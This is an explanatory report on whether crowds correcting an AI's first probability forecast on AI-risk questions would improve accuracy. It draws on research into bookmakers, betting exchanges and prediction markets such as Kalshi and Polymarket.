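# An AI's first forecast, corrected by a crowd: evidence from bookmakers, exchanges and prediction markets for forecasting AI risk

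## What does it mean for one forecaster to go first and a crowd to correct it?

A probability forecast gives the chance, from 0 to 100%, that an event will happen. Several institutions produce such forecasts by letting many people act on a number that somebody has already posted. The most familiar is the bookmaker, a firm that sets odds on an event, takes the other side of every bet, and changes the odds as bets come in. Betting exchanges, prediction markets and forecasting platforms produce forecasts in other ways.

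Forecasts of the risks from artificial intelligence could follow the bookmaker's pattern. An AI system would post the first probability on a question (the first forecast), and people or other AI systems would then change it. Each change is a correction. This is appealing mostly because an AI system can estimate probabilities for thousands of questions in an afternoon, including ones too obscure for anyone to bother with, and people can focus on the questions they know something about.

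### The life of a bookmaker's price

When a football match is a week away, the first odds a bookmaker posts are its opening price. *Information and Market Structure* (Whelan, 2026), a set of economics lectures from University College Dublin, describes how these odds change at a "sharp" bookmaker, one that caters to professionals. The firm sets the opening price using its internal models and accepts only small bets at first, because uncertainty is highest then. Professional bettors compare the price with their own estimates and bet when the two differ. They are informed traders, meaning they know or have worked out something that the price does not yet reflect. When many of them bet on the same side, the bookmaker moves the odds quickly. As the odds settle, it raises its betting limits. Betting stops at kick-off, and the last odds are the closing price.

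Who places a bet matters at least as much as its size. A bookmaker quoted in CBS Sports' *What causes sports betting odds to change?* would change the odds for a bet of $5,000 or $10,000 from a respected customer. Bookmakers often ignore large bets from recreational players, according to Circa Las Vegas' *How Lines Are Set*, an account from inside the trade. Size alone can still move the odds. Before the 2022 Super Bowl, the bookmaker Caesars opened the Los Angeles Rams at -180, which means staking $180 to win $100, and moved to -185 after a six-figure bet, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported. To break even, a bettor would need the Rams to win 64.3% of the time at the opening odds and 64.9% after the move, a difference of about 0.6 percentage points.

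Two features make this work as a way of gathering information. First, *The Book Balancing Myth* (Whelan, 2026) explains that bettors keep the odds at which they bet, however far the price moves later. Whoever spots an error first therefore gains most from it. Second, Whelan describes sharp bookmakers as in effect buying information from winning customers, and low early betting limits keep the cost down. Other bookmakers then copy the corrected price. Circa Las Vegas credits bettors, not the oddsmaker, with truly setting the line, but a trade account can't settle the empirical question of how much bettors improve an opening price.

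There is a limit to how accurate such a price can get. Economists call a price efficient to the degree that it already reflects the available information, so that no simple rule beats it. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if prices were perfectly efficient, nobody would pay to gather information, and then prices could not reflect it. Some error has to remain so that people can profit from correcting it. This is a problem for the AI proposal, because the better the first forecast is, the less anyone gains by checking it, and the longer a rare bad error may stand.

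### An AI in the bookmaker's place

Now put an AI system where the bookmaker's model was. It would be something like the one in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to produce probabilities. Give it this question:

*Will an AI-enabled cyberattack cause at least $1 billion in documented losses before 1 January 2028?*

The AI posts a forecast of 10%. A security researcher thinks that is too low and raises it to 16%. An insurance analyst who knows how such losses get reported raises it to 23%. Someone else lowers it, and it settles at 20%. These numbers are invented and serve as an illustration throughout.

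AI-enabled attacks are already common. Forlini (2026) reported on them for Fortune in October, in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, and IBM (2026) classed one in four malicious data breaches as AI-enabled, at an average cost of $6 million. The threshold in the question is more than 160 times that average, but single incidents do reach it. In February 2025, North Korean hackers took $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Surnow cites this case in *Who Pays?*, while warning that the costs of cyberattacks are hard to estimate. Most of the doubt is therefore about whether one attack will cause a loss that large, and whether anyone will document both the loss and the AI's part in it.

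A forecasting question needs rules for its resolution, the official decision that it came out yes or no. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered attacks on critical infrastructure in the G20 countries before July 2026. It accepted credible reporting that explicitly called an attack "AI-enabled", "AI-powered" or the like. A corrector could therefore have an edge from understanding malware or accounting, or just from reading the rules more carefully than the AI did. The crowd finished at 4%, and the answer was no. A similar earlier question, Metaculus' *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023), had the same billion-dollar threshold but required wide attribution to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The crowd stood at 0.5%, and the answer was again no.

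### Four ways to produce a number

A bookmaker quotes odds, and turning them into a probability takes two steps. Suppose it offers decimal odds of 4.75 on yes and 1.19 on no, meaning that a winning $1 bet returns $4.75 or $1.19, stake included. Take the inverse of each and add them, then divide the inverse for yes by the total:

1/4.75 + 1/1.19 = 0.211 + 0.840 = 1.051

0.211 / 1.051 = 0.20, or 20%

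With fair odds, the first line would come to 1. The excess reflects the bookmaker's margin, the share of each stake it expects to keep, which is 1 − 1/1.051, or about 4.8%. The method comes from Whelan's *Basics of Betting Markets* (2026). Whelan warns that it assumes the bookmaker takes the same margin on every outcome. Where long shots carry a larger margin, the method overstates their chances and understates what the average bet loses, as Hegarty and Whelan (2023) show in *Calculating The Bookmaker's Margin*. That error would matter for forecasting AI risk because many questions about AI disasters concern long shots.

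An exchange doesn't bet. Participants post offers in an order book and accept each other's, and the exchange earns its money from fees. Prediction markets that run this way trade a contract that pays $1 if the event happens and quote it between 1 and 99 cents, so the price can be read directly as a probability. On the cyberattack question, the best offer to buy might be 18 cents and the best offer to sell 22. If a large insurer announces heavy losses, traders buy the contracts on sale at 22, other sellers cancel their offers, and new offers appear at higher prices. *Betting Exchanges and Prediction Markets* (Whelan, 2026) gives a simplified model in which everyone bets one unit and the price settles at the median belief. In a real exchange, people who stake more have more influence on the price.

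Nobody has to go first on an exchange, and an empty order book has no price. An AI could go first only by posting offers to buy and to sell, backed by somebody's money.

An automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and moves it by a fixed formula after each trade, needs a starting price. A standard version is the logarithmic market scoring rule, one of the designs in *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024). The operator can set the opening price to match the AI's forecast of 10%. A trader who believes 20% then buys contracts, each at a slightly higher price than the last, and stops when the quote reaches 20 cents on a $1 contract. The operator also chooses the liquidity, which is how much people can trade before the price moves noticeably. Of the four designs, this one fits the proposal most literally, because the AI's forecast sets the opening price and anyone can correct it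 without waiting for someone to trade with.

In a prediction poll, forecasters state probabilities and the platform combines them statistically, without any trading. Metaculus, a large public platform, takes the median and gives recent forecasts more weight. If an AI goes first on such a platform with a forecast of 10%, that forecast is one entry among many and loses weight as it ages, though it may still influence everyone who sees it.

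### Scoring the correction

To say that the crowd improved on the AI one needs a score. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0, averaged over questions. Lower is better. If the attack happens, a forecast of 10% scores 0.81 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64. If it doesn't, they score 0.01 and 0.04. Suppose that 20% is in fact right. The expected scores are then:

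AI at 10%: 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.170

Crowd at 20%: 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.160

The gain of 0.010 is the square of the ten-point error that the crowd removed. Luck can easily hide a gain this small, because four times out of five the attack does not happen and the AI's worse forecast gets the better score. On the same assumptions, it would take roughly 250 independent questions of this kind for the average gain to be two standard errors above zero. A single "no" on a question like RAND's is therefore almost no evidence about whether 4% was a better forecast than 1% or 10%.

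Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* gives the example of 70% forecasts, which should come true about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is a weak standard. If half of a set of events have a 5% chance and half have a 35% chance, a forecaster who gives every event 20% is perfectly calibrated, with an expected Brier score of 0.160. A forecaster who can tell the two groups apart and gives each its true chance is also calibrated, but has a lower, and so better, expected score of about 0.138.

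Accuracy in this sense is the first of three tests for any of the designs. The second is speed, or how long the forecast takes to reflect news such as an insurer confirming a $1.2 billion loss. Economists call this process price discovery, and judge it by how fully the price reflects the information as well as how quickly. The third is resistance to manipulation, or how far somebody can push the forecast away from an honest estimate, for how long and at what cost. A firm selling security software might like to see 40% in the headlines, and an AI developer might prefer 2%. Speed and resistance to manipulation conflict to some extent, because a price that jumps on one small trade reflects news quickly but is also cheap to manipulate.

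### Where the analogy is loose

Bookmakers set prices to make a profit, and the most profitable price may not be the most accurate one. Levitt (2002), in *How Do Markets Function?*, analyses this for American football, where bettors back a team to beat a points handicap and typically stake $1.10 to win $1. If the handicap gives each side an even chance, the bookmaker expects to earn 5 cents per bet, however the money is split between the teams. Suppose instead that bettors like favourites so much that 60% of the money still backs the favourite when the bookmaker sets a handicap it will beat only 48% of the time. By Levitt's formula, the expected profit rises to 5.8 cents. The bookmaker has deliberately shaded the price, which makes it a worse forecast. But it can't shade the price too far, because bettors who know the true odds would start to profit by backing the other side.

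The operator of a public forecast should want accuracy and has no such reason to shade the number. But a bookmaker that posts a bad price loses money to the bettors who correct it, whereas an AI system that posts 10% when it should have posted 20% loses nothing. Unless a sponsor puts up money, the people who correct the AI work for prizes, reputation or the pleasure of being right. A bookmaker can also use its judgment to decide which bets deserve a response, while a public forecast needs a rule. That rule could be an automated market maker's formula or a procedure by which the AI revises its forecast after seeing what the crowd did.

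### Correcting in sequence or averaging

In the main alternative, several forecasters, including the AI, each give a probability without seeing the others', and the operator averages them using weights fixed beforehand. If the AI gives 10% and four people give 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, the average with equal weights is 20%, the same forecast that the sequence of corrections produced.

Averaging forecasts and correcting them in sequence give different answers when people hold different evidence. Suppose everybody would start from 5%, and two forecasters have each found a separate fact that doubles the odds. If they work alone, each arrives at 9.5%, and so does their average. If they work in sequence, the second sees the first's 9.5%, doubles the odds again and arrives at 17.4%, which is right if the two facts are independent. The average can't get there because it can't leave the range of its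 inputs. But if both have found the same fact, the average is right and the sequential forecast counts that fact twice. Correcting in sequence is therefore harder, because people have to judge what evidence the current number already includes. If an AI posts 10% without giving reasons, they have little basis for that judgment.

Averaging also gives every forecaster the same weight, however much they know. If the fifth forecaster in the earlier example says 99% instead of 30%, the average becomes 34%, whether they have read the insurer's confirmed loss figures or are playing a prank. In a sequence, they can move the number straight to 99%. That is excellent if they have read the figures, but a prank leaves the forecast badly wrong until somebody who is watching and has a reason to act moves it back. An operator can also combine the methods by collecting sealed forecasts, averaging them with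 the AI's, and opening the market at the average.

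## How much do bettors improve a bookmaker's opening price?

Sports betting is the closest existing test of the proposal. The game is over within days of the opening price, and anyone can then check whether the opening or the closing price was more accurate.

Much of the American evidence comes from handicaps, which are also rough forecasts of the winning margin. If a basketball team opens as a six-point favourite and closes as an eight-point favourite, betting has raised the forecast by two points.

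Gandar, Dare and colleagues (1998), in *Informed Traders and Price Variations in the Betting Market*, compared opening and closing handicaps for professional basketball games and found the closing ones significantly more accurate. The moves were also about the right size. When a handicap rose by two points, for example, the opening handicap had on average been about two points too low, and the bias was gone by the close. They concluded that informed traders have real influence in this market. Three of the same economists, Gandar, Zuber and Dare (2000), then studied bets on the total points in a game and again found the closing price more accurate.

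### A small gain beside a large error

A statistically significant gain in accuracy can still be tiny. If bettors' price moves are right on average, as Gandar and colleagues found, the mean squared error falls by the mean squared size of the move, so the gain depends on how far bettors move the price.

In American football they don't move it far. Szalkowski and Nelson (2012), in *The Performance of Betting Lines for Predicting the Outcome of NFL Games*, collected 2,560 games from ten seasons of the National Football League (NFL). In more than 2,000 of them the handicap moved by one point or less. The final margin missed the closing handicap with a standard deviation of 13.588 points, nearly two touchdowns. Suppose that every handicap had moved by exactly one point and that the moves were right on average:

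Squared error at the close: 13.588² = 184.6

Squared error at the opening: 184.6 + 1² = 185.6

Typical error at the opening: √185.6 = 13.62 points

Bettors would have cut the typical error from 13.62 points to 13.59. Even if every handicap had moved by three points, the error would have fallen only from 13.9 to 13.6.

The gain looks just as small in probabilities. Szalkowski and Nelson's formula gives a three-point favourite a 58.7% chance of winning and a four-point favourite 61.6%. Correcting a forecast from 58.7% to 61.6% improves the expected Brier score, which is about 0.24, by 0.0008. A gain of that size would be two standard errors above zero only after roughly 4,700 games, or eighteen NFL regular seasons. This is probably one reason studies of line moves disagree so much.

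Most of the 13.6 points, though, is luck that no forecaster could remove. Szalkowski and Nelson cite a standard deviation of 13.9 for the seasons from 1981 to 1984, so decades of better data have barely reduced the error. The bettors' contribution is tiny compared with the total error, but it may be a large part of the removable error, which nobody can measure directly.

Comparing opening and closing prices is also an imprecise way to measure what people add. It can understate their contribution, because the recorded opening price may already include some corrections. Szalkowski and Nelson describe how bookmakers show their first handicap to a small group of knowledgeable bettors, adjust it, and only then release it to the public as the opening line. The comparison can also overstate how many mistakes people fix, because players get injured and weather forecasts change between the opening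 and the close. A bookmaker's model would pick up some of that news too if someone reran it just before the game. An operator can rerun an AI forecaster every hour at little cost, so the fair comparison for the AI proposal is between the crowd's final number and the AI's latest one.

Some of the errors that bettors find are fairly specific. Krieger, Pace and colleagues found that betting at the opening handicap against teams that had already secured a playoff place was consistently profitable, presumably because such teams try less hard. An AI forecaster could easily make the same sort of mistake if it had good statistics but didn't account for what the people involved want.

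Bettors don't always fully correct the errors they notice. *Learning, Price Formation and the Early Season Bias in the NBA* (Baryla, Borghesi and colleagues, 2007) found that bookmakers' forecasts of total points were biased early in each basketball season. Betting generally moved the forecasts in the right direction, but not far enough. Bets placed against the closing price using a simple rule still won 56.72% of the time, above the 52.4% needed to break even at standard terms. *The Impact of Information Release on Line Accuracy and Line Movement* (Kang and Salaga) found that as teams played more games, opening prices became more accurate and moved less. If these patterns carry over to AI forecasts, people should have the most to correct where the AI has little information, but they may also leave more of the error in place.

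### Bookmakers who barely move

Levitt takes a less favorable view of bettors. In the 2001–02 NFL season, bookmakers changed each handicap an average of 1.4 times in the five days before the game, and 85% of the changes were by half a point, the smallest step possible. Levitt thinks this is because bookmakers predict games better than the typical bettor, and so have little reason to change the handicap in response to bets.

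The evidence comes from a contest at an online bookmaker, in which 285 people each paid $250 to enter and picked five games a week against the handicap, making 19,770 picks in total. In the median game almost two thirds of the picks were on one side, so the bookmaker can't have been trying to balance the bets. The picks won 50.1% of the time, and contestants who had done well earlier in the season did no better later on. The least popular quarter of picks won only 46.6% of the time, which is weak evidence that the crowd knew something, but the relation between popularity and winning was not statistically significant.

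The contestants even had an advantage over ordinary bettors. The contest fixed its handicaps on Tuesday but accepted picks until Friday, so contestants could see how bookmakers had since moved their prices and pick the side that the contest's handicap now seemed to favour. Either those moves contained little information or few contestants used them.

This conflicts with Gandar and colleagues less than it seems to, because Levitt tested whether keen bettors in general can beat the bookmaker, while a bookmaker's price may respond to a handful of people. One season is too short to identify those people. Over 85 picks, someone with a true win rate of 55% would average about four more wins than someone flipping a coin, but the standard deviation from luck alone is 4.6 wins. Levitt's tests could have detected widespread skill, but not two or three skilled bettors among 285. Levitt also accepts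 that bettors with large bankrolls outside the sample might behave differently.

Favourites beat the handicap in only 48.2% of 4,793 NFL games between 1980 and 2001, which fits Levitt's account of shaded prices. Evidence from other sports is weaker. *Price Setting in the NBA Gambling Market* (Paul and Weinbach, 2008) found similarly lopsided betting in basketball, but betting against the crowd was not profitable. *The profit-bias identity in sports betting* (Dmochowski, 2026) found no detectable shading of prices in 1,139 Major League Baseball games, although the public strongly preferred to bet on favourites. The bookmaker earned about as much as its margin alone would bring in.

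Dmochowski also tested whether the public's money tended to go to the eventual winner or the eventual loser. It did neither, both in games where the bookmaker favoured the home side and in games where the bookmaker favoured the away side. If this is right, the average bettor's money contained no information about the result that was not already in the price, and a bookmaker could ignore most of it without losing accuracy.

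### Corrections that go too far

Prices do not always get more accurate as betting continues. In *Inefficient Forecasts at the Sportsbook*, Simon (2024) followed prices from opening to close at four bookmakers for each of 3,681 baseball games. The forecasts were mostly reliable, but for day games at weekends, the price at the start was significantly worse than the price 90 minutes earlier, even though more information was available by then. Casual bettors arriving on a Saturday afternoon might explain that, but this is a guess.

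Simon also found that price moves tended to reverse, with a rise followed by a fall more often than it should have been. When a price absorbs news properly, the last move doesn't help predict the next one, so this pattern points to overreaction.

Moskowitz (2021), in *Asset Pricing and Sports Betting*, reached a similar conclusion by measuring how much of a price move is reversed by the game's result. An earlier draft covers 59,592 games in four American sports. Moskowitz treats each bet as an asset with an opening price, a closing price and a final payoff, and estimates how the return from opening to close predicts the return from close to payoff. A coefficient of 0 would mean that moves are right on average, while −1 would mean that they are pure noise and the result reverses them completely. For bets on handicaps and total points in basketball and football, the estimate was around −0.5,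 so about half of the typical move was noise or overreaction.

This is worse news for correctors than it may sound. Suppose a price opens at 50% and closes at 60%, and half of the move is unjustified, so that the right number is 55%. The opening price was five points too low and the closing price is five points too high. On the Brier score they are equally good, and all that betting has achieved nothing. In general, if *b* is the coefficient:

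Gain in squared error = (1 + 2*b*) × (size of the move)²

Moskowitz works with returns, so the conversion to probabilities is only approximate. If *b* is 0, as Gandar and colleagues in effect found, the whole move counts as an improvement by bettors. If *b* is −0.5, the best forecast is halfway between the opening and closing prices, so bettors have made the price no more accurate overall. Below −0.5, they have made it less accurate.

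It isn't clear which estimate to believe. Moskowitz's basketball data begin in 1999, after Gandar and colleagues had published, so the market may have changed. The closing price also enters both of Moskowitz's returns, so random errors in the recorded closing prices would push the coefficient below zero even if bettors made no mistakes. Moskowitz checked whether bookmakers were moving prices to protect themselves from informed bettors and found no sign of it. The reversals were no stronger in heavily bet games than in lightly bet ones.

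Moskowitz argues that bettors bet too much on teams with good recent results. The mistake persists because the bookmaker's margin is larger than the profit from correcting it. Such mistakes might be less persistent in a public forecast without a margin, provided somebody has another reason to fix small errors.

*Information and Market Efficiency* (Bouchard, 2019), a Harvard undergraduate thesis on 11,863 baseball games, found that closing prices had larger errors when prices had moved more. It would be a mistake to read much into this, because a large move often means that something unexpected has happened, and such games may be harder to forecast anyway.

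Claims of easy profit deserve even more suspicion. Simon and many other researchers report simple betting strategies that would have made significant profits. *Efficient Spread Betting Markets* (Vandenbruaene, De Ceuster and Annaert, 2022) reviewed 628 such strategies for handicap bets. When researchers test hundreds of strategies, some will work by luck. Once the reviewers set a threshold strict enough to allow for this, none was significantly profitable after costs. They did find predictable errors, such as misjudged underdogs, that were too small to make money from, though a forecaster who cares about accuracy would still want to remove them.

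### What beating the closing price shows

Many bettors judge themselves by whether they got better odds than the closing price. Someone who bets at decimal odds of 2.10 and sees them close at 2.00 has beaten the close by 5%. Bettors like this measure because they don't have to wait for hundreds of results to separate skill from luck.

In *The Truth about Closing Line Value*, Whelan tested whether bets that beat the closing odds make a profit. The data covered 3,670 basketball games from three recent seasons, with odds from about ten bookmakers per bet, collected between a day and ten minutes before the start. Whelan sorted the bets into ten equal groups by how far they beat the median closing odds. Five groups beat the close, but three of them made no profit. The second-best group beat it by 5% on average and made only 0.2%, while the best group made 11.4%. Beating the close shows that the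 odds later moved toward the bettor's view, but to make money the bettor also has to overcome a margin of about 4.5%.

Whelan's numbers offer a rough check on Moskowitz's. If the closing odds are right apart from the margin, a bet at 5% better odds should return:

1.05 × 0.955 − 1 = 0.003, or 0.3%

That is very close to the 0.2% that Whelan found. If half of the 5% had been unjustified, the bets would have lost about 2%. So closing prices in recent basketball seasons seem to be as accurate as their reputation suggests. The check is imperfect, because some of Whelan's bets beat the closing price only when one bookmaker was out of line with the rest, and it is easier to correct one bookmaker's price than the whole market's.

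Scoring forecasters against a later price would be useful for questions about AI that take years to resolve. In the cyberattack example, the security researcher who raised the forecast from 10% to 16% could get some credit once it settled at 20%, long before 2028. But if the crowd overreacts, this method rewards people for guessing how the crowd will move the forecast.

### The people bookmakers turn away

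Bookmakers treat beating the closing price as a sign of skill. When the Massachusetts regulator asked its licensed bookmakers for data, an analyst confirmed that customers who consistently beat the closing price were more likely to have their betting limits cut (Massachusetts Gaming Commission, *Meeting Materials 9.30.25 OPEN*, 2025). On average, bookmakers had limited 0.64% of accounts. Of these customers, 82.4% could stake at most 49% of the normal maximum, and 12.7% could stake only 1% of it (Dorson, *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited*, 2025). If skilled bettors were equally rare among Levitt's contestants, there would have been about two.

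Some of the bettors whom bookmakers limit don't know much about sport. Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, bet on football without forecasting the matches themselves. They averaged the odds of up to 32 bookmakers and bet whenever one offered clearly more than the average justified. In a simulation covering ten years and 56,435 bets, this strategy returned 3.5%. They then bet real money for five months and made a profit, but within weeks some bookmakers began severely restricting their accounts, and they had to stop. Their bets could correct individual bookmakers' odds, but they added no information to the average price, which was already very accurate.

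Bookmakers have a good commercial reason to limit some customers' bets. Whelan, in *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?*, argues that if insiders made up even a small fraction of betting, bookmakers would have to cut their odds so much that ordinary customers would stop betting. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Minutes 9.30.25 OPEN* (2025) record a consultant's warning that if the state forced bookmakers to accept minimum bets from everyone, they might make the product worse for recreational customers. In December 2025 the commission voted only to require bookmakers to tell customers that they are limited, and why, the Daily Hampshire Gazette reported.

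A public forecaster should most want the people whom a bookmaker restricts, and should give them more influence, because it doesn't take the losing side of their bets. It also needs them more. A bookmaker that turns winners away can copy its prices from one that accepts them, but on an obscure question about AI there may be nobody to copy. These people are harder for a public forecaster to find. Informed bettors seek out bookmakers to win money, and a bookmaker can identify them from their results on hundreds of bets that settle quickly. Few experts on AI-enabled cyberattacks have a comparable record.

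Evidence from sport gives only moderate support for letting people correct an AI's forecast. Bookmakers' opening prices are good, betting improves them a little on average, and some of the moves are noise. This evidence can't show that an AI's first forecast would be as good as a bookmaker's, and if it were much worse, people could improve it more. At first, it is probably sensible to accept only part of each correction. If the crowd moves the cyberattack forecast from 10% to 20%, an operator persuaded by Gandar and colleagues would publish 20%, and one persuaded by Moskowitz would publish 15%. With corrections that large, a few hundred resolved questions would begin to show which operator was right.

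## Are exchanges and prediction markets more accurate or faster than bookmakers?

An exchange has no reason to turn away winning customers, because they win money from other customers and the exchange collects its fees either way. Many bookmakers do turn them away, so exchange prices should contain information that those bookmakers' odds lack. In sport, exchange prices do seem slightly more accurate than bookmakers' odds, at least on events that attract a lot of betting.

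### Comparisons on the same events

Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch (2010), in *Prediction Accuracy of Different Market Structures*, compared bookmakers with Betfair, the largest exchange, on 5,478 football matches in Europe's top leagues. Betfair's odds gave more accurate forecasts. They also simulated betting with a bookmaker whenever its odds were more generous than Betfair's. These bets did better than average and in some cases made a profit. To profit from an even-money bet with a 5% margin, a bettor needs the bookmaker's probability to be wrong by about 2.6 percentage points. The average gap over all matches was presumably smaller, because the strategy selected bets on which bookmakers looked too generous. Reade (2014), in *Information and Predictability*, cites the same study as evidence that exchanges offer better odds, though not necessarily better forecasts.

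In horse racing, long shots win less often than bookmakers' odds imply and favourites win more often, a pattern known as the favourite-longshot bias. *Market Efficiency in Person‐to‐Person Betting* (Smith, Paton and Vaughan Williams, 2006) found much less of this bias on exchanges than in traditional betting on the same British races. According to *Agreeing to Disagree* (Whelan, 2026), the sample was 799 races and the average odds on Betfair showed no such bias.

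Bookmakers and exchanges can copy each other's prices, which makes it hard to tell which design produced a good forecast. The same three economists addressed this problem in *Do bookmakers possess superior skills to bettors in predicting outcomes?* (2009) by looking separately at cases where the two prices differed significantly. The exchange's odds still contained more information about who would win. But the economists found this advantage in markets with high liquidity, so it may not extend to races that few people bet on.

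Spann and Skiera (2009), in *Sports forecasting*, compared a prediction market, a bookmaker and a newspaper tipster on three seasons of German football. They counted how often each one's most likely result came true. Kendall, who summarises the paper on a personal website, gives the hit rates for the 678 matches that all three covered:

| Method | Correct results | Number of matches |
|---|---|---|
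| Prediction market | 54.28% | 368 |
| Bookmaker | 53.69% | 364 |
| Always picking the home team | 50.88% | 345 |
| Tipster | 42.63% | 289 |

The market called four more matches correctly than the bookmaker did. On the larger set of 837 matches that only these two covered, the bookmaker called two more correctly. They were about equally accurate, and both were far better than the tipster, who would have done better by picking the home team every time. The market did this with play money. Hit rates are a crude measure, though, because a forecaster who gives the winner a 40% chance can get the same credit as one who gives it 90%.

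All three methods picked the same result in 380 matches, and 57.11% of those picks were right. The methods probably agreed on matches with a clear favourite, which are easier to forecast, so this figure doesn't show that agreement makes a forecast better.

Reade repeated the comparison with 58 bookmakers, exchanges and the users of an odds website, on matches in the top five English divisions between 2011 and 2014. The website's users did worst. Betting strategies built on the bookmakers' and exchanges' forecasts never made a significant profit. Forecasts were generally better in divisions where more information was available and results were more predictable. People searched Google for the Premier League more than a hundred times as often as for the fifth division, where many teams are semi-professional. But the Premier League also has larger differences in quality between teams, so this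 doesn't prove that attention improves forecasts.

In football, then, bookmakers and exchanges differ much less from each other than either does from a tipster. This suggests that having people with a reason to correct an AI's forecast matters more than choosing the best kind of venue for them.

### Kalshi and Polymarket in the 2024 election

The largest prediction markets today are Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange, and Polymarket, which began as an offshore platform that settles trades on a blockchain. Traders exchanged roughly $3.6 billion on Polymarket's main market for the 2024 presidential election and more than $250 million on Kalshi's.

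Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, calculated Brier scores for eight forecasters of that election on each day of the final month. Kalshi, Polymarket, Betfair and British bookmakers scored between 0.166 and 0.185. Nate Silver's poll-based model scored 0.241, and the models from FiveThirtyEight and The Economist scored 0.252. They describe this result as decisive.

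The gap in scores is less decisive than it sounds, because it is roughly the difference between giving 58% and giving 50% to something that then happened. A forecaster who gave Donald Trump a 58% chance every day would have scored 0.176, and one who gave him 50% would have scored 0.250. Had Kamala Harris won, the first would have scored 0.336 and the second still 0.250. Kalshi also did better than the poll-based models in all seven battleground states, but Trump won all seven, and an error in the polls tends to affect many states at once. The nineteen Senate races add some evidence, though they come from the same election and the same polls.

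The four venues without tight limits on stakes scored almost the same, although one is a group of bookmakers and the other three match customers with each other. PredictIt, an exchange that limits each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219, which is between the scores of the other venues and those of the models.

The paper is more informative about why a market can work with an unrepresentative crowd. Kalshi gave Crane and Strumpf anonymised records of every trade. The traders were 86% male and half were under 30. Most of their money came from Democratic areas, yet Kalshi's price favoured Trump more than the polls did. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Harris and had the lowest returns. Those who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the money, and the side they took was unrelated to how their neighbours voted. Active traders seem to have set the price according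 to what they thought would happen, regardless of who the other traders wanted to win.

This resembles the way bookmakers respond to a few respected customers and ignore the others. It also suggests that a crowd correcting forecasts of AI risk needn't represent the public, as long as some of its members follow the questions closely and gain from being right. In 2016, PredictIt traders' bets followed their registered party more closely than Kalshi traders' bets followed local politics in 2024. Crane and Strumpf attribute this to PredictIt's cap on stakes, which limited how much traders could gain from being right. The two groups differ in other ways too, so the cap may not be the whole explanation.

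Economic data provide a better test in one respect, because governments publish inflation and unemployment figures every month and no single outcome dominates. Crane and Strumpf report that Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) found Kalshi's markets predict these figures at least as accurately as the consensus of professional forecasters surveyed by Bloomberg. Timing may explain some of this, since traders can act until shortly before the release, while an economist may have answered the survey days earlier.

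### What a price of five cents means

A good average score can hide large errors on long shots. Before Kalshi and Polymarket grew, most evidence on this came from horse racing. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) used 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026 to calculate what buyers would have earned by holding each contract until it resolved.

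If every dollar counts equally, long shots (purchases below 10 cents) lost 19.3% of the money spent on them, while purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.8%. If every contract counts equally, long shots lost 6.3%. But Polymarket groups contracts into events, such as an election with one contract per candidate, and if every event counts equally, long shots gained 4.1%.

The answer changes this much because returns on long shots tend to be worse in events with many contracts and in events where people spend the most on long shots. An election with thirty long-shot candidates counts thirty times in one calculation and once in another. Even with so many trades, the 95% confidence interval for the loss per dollar includes zero. Thousands of purchases on one event all depend on the same outcome, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent trades would.

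Kalshi's long shots have done worse. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, in *Makers and Takers*, found that people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. Suppose a contract costs 5 cents and its buyers lose at one of these average rates. The chance that it pays out would be:

| Average return | Implied chance at a price of 5 cents |
|---|---|
| −60% (Kalshi) | 2.0% |
| −19.3% (Polymarket, per dollar) | 4.0% |
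| −6.3% (Polymarket, per contract) | 4.7% |
| +4.1% (Polymarket, per event) | 5.2% |

Such errors barely affect the Brier score. If the true chance is 2%, replacing a forecast of 5% with 2% improves the expected score by only 0.0009. But an insurer or a government that used the 5% forecast to decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster would be overestimating the risk by a factor of 2.5.

An operator could correct market prices for this bias if it were stable, but it varies by subject. On Polymarket, bets on long shots lost money and bets on favourites made money in politics and cryptocurrency, in both of Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's first two calculations. In sport, bets on long shots made money. Results for technology, the category most likely to contain questions about AI, depended on the calculation, and that category accounted for only 1.1% of spending. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot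 Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites evidence of an especially large bias in weather markets. It also warns that pooling forecasts made long before an event with those made just before it can hide opposite errors.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) also concludes, from 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, that the probability a price implies depends on the subject, how far off the event is and how much people are trading. Nobody has such a record for AI disasters, so there is no reliable way to tell whether a market price of 5% should be read as a probability of 2% or 5%.

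### Posting an offer and accepting one

Every trade in an order book has a maker, who posts an offer, and a taker, who accepts it. An AI that went first on an exchange would be a maker. It might lose money on average, because whoever accepts its offer may have information it lacks.

Whelan's study of Betfair covers more than 200,000 football matches between 2022 and 2024 and identifies the maker and the taker in each trade. Makers roughly broke even on most bets placed before kick-off, while takers lost, especially when they backed long shots. The difference was larger on Kalshi, where Bürgi, Deng and Whelan found that makers lost about 10% on average and takers lost more than 30%.

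Whelan explains this with a model in which people disagree about the probability of an outcome. Those with the strongest opinions accept whatever odds are available to be certain of getting a bet, while those with milder opinions offer a bet at odds better for themselves and risk finding nobody to accept it. If the crowd's average belief is right, the people with the strongest opinions are also the most mistaken, so the people who accept offers lose. An error of five percentage points costs more on a long shot, because believing in a 10% chance when the truth is 5% is wrong by a factor of two, while believing in 55% when the truth is 50% is wrong by only a tenth.

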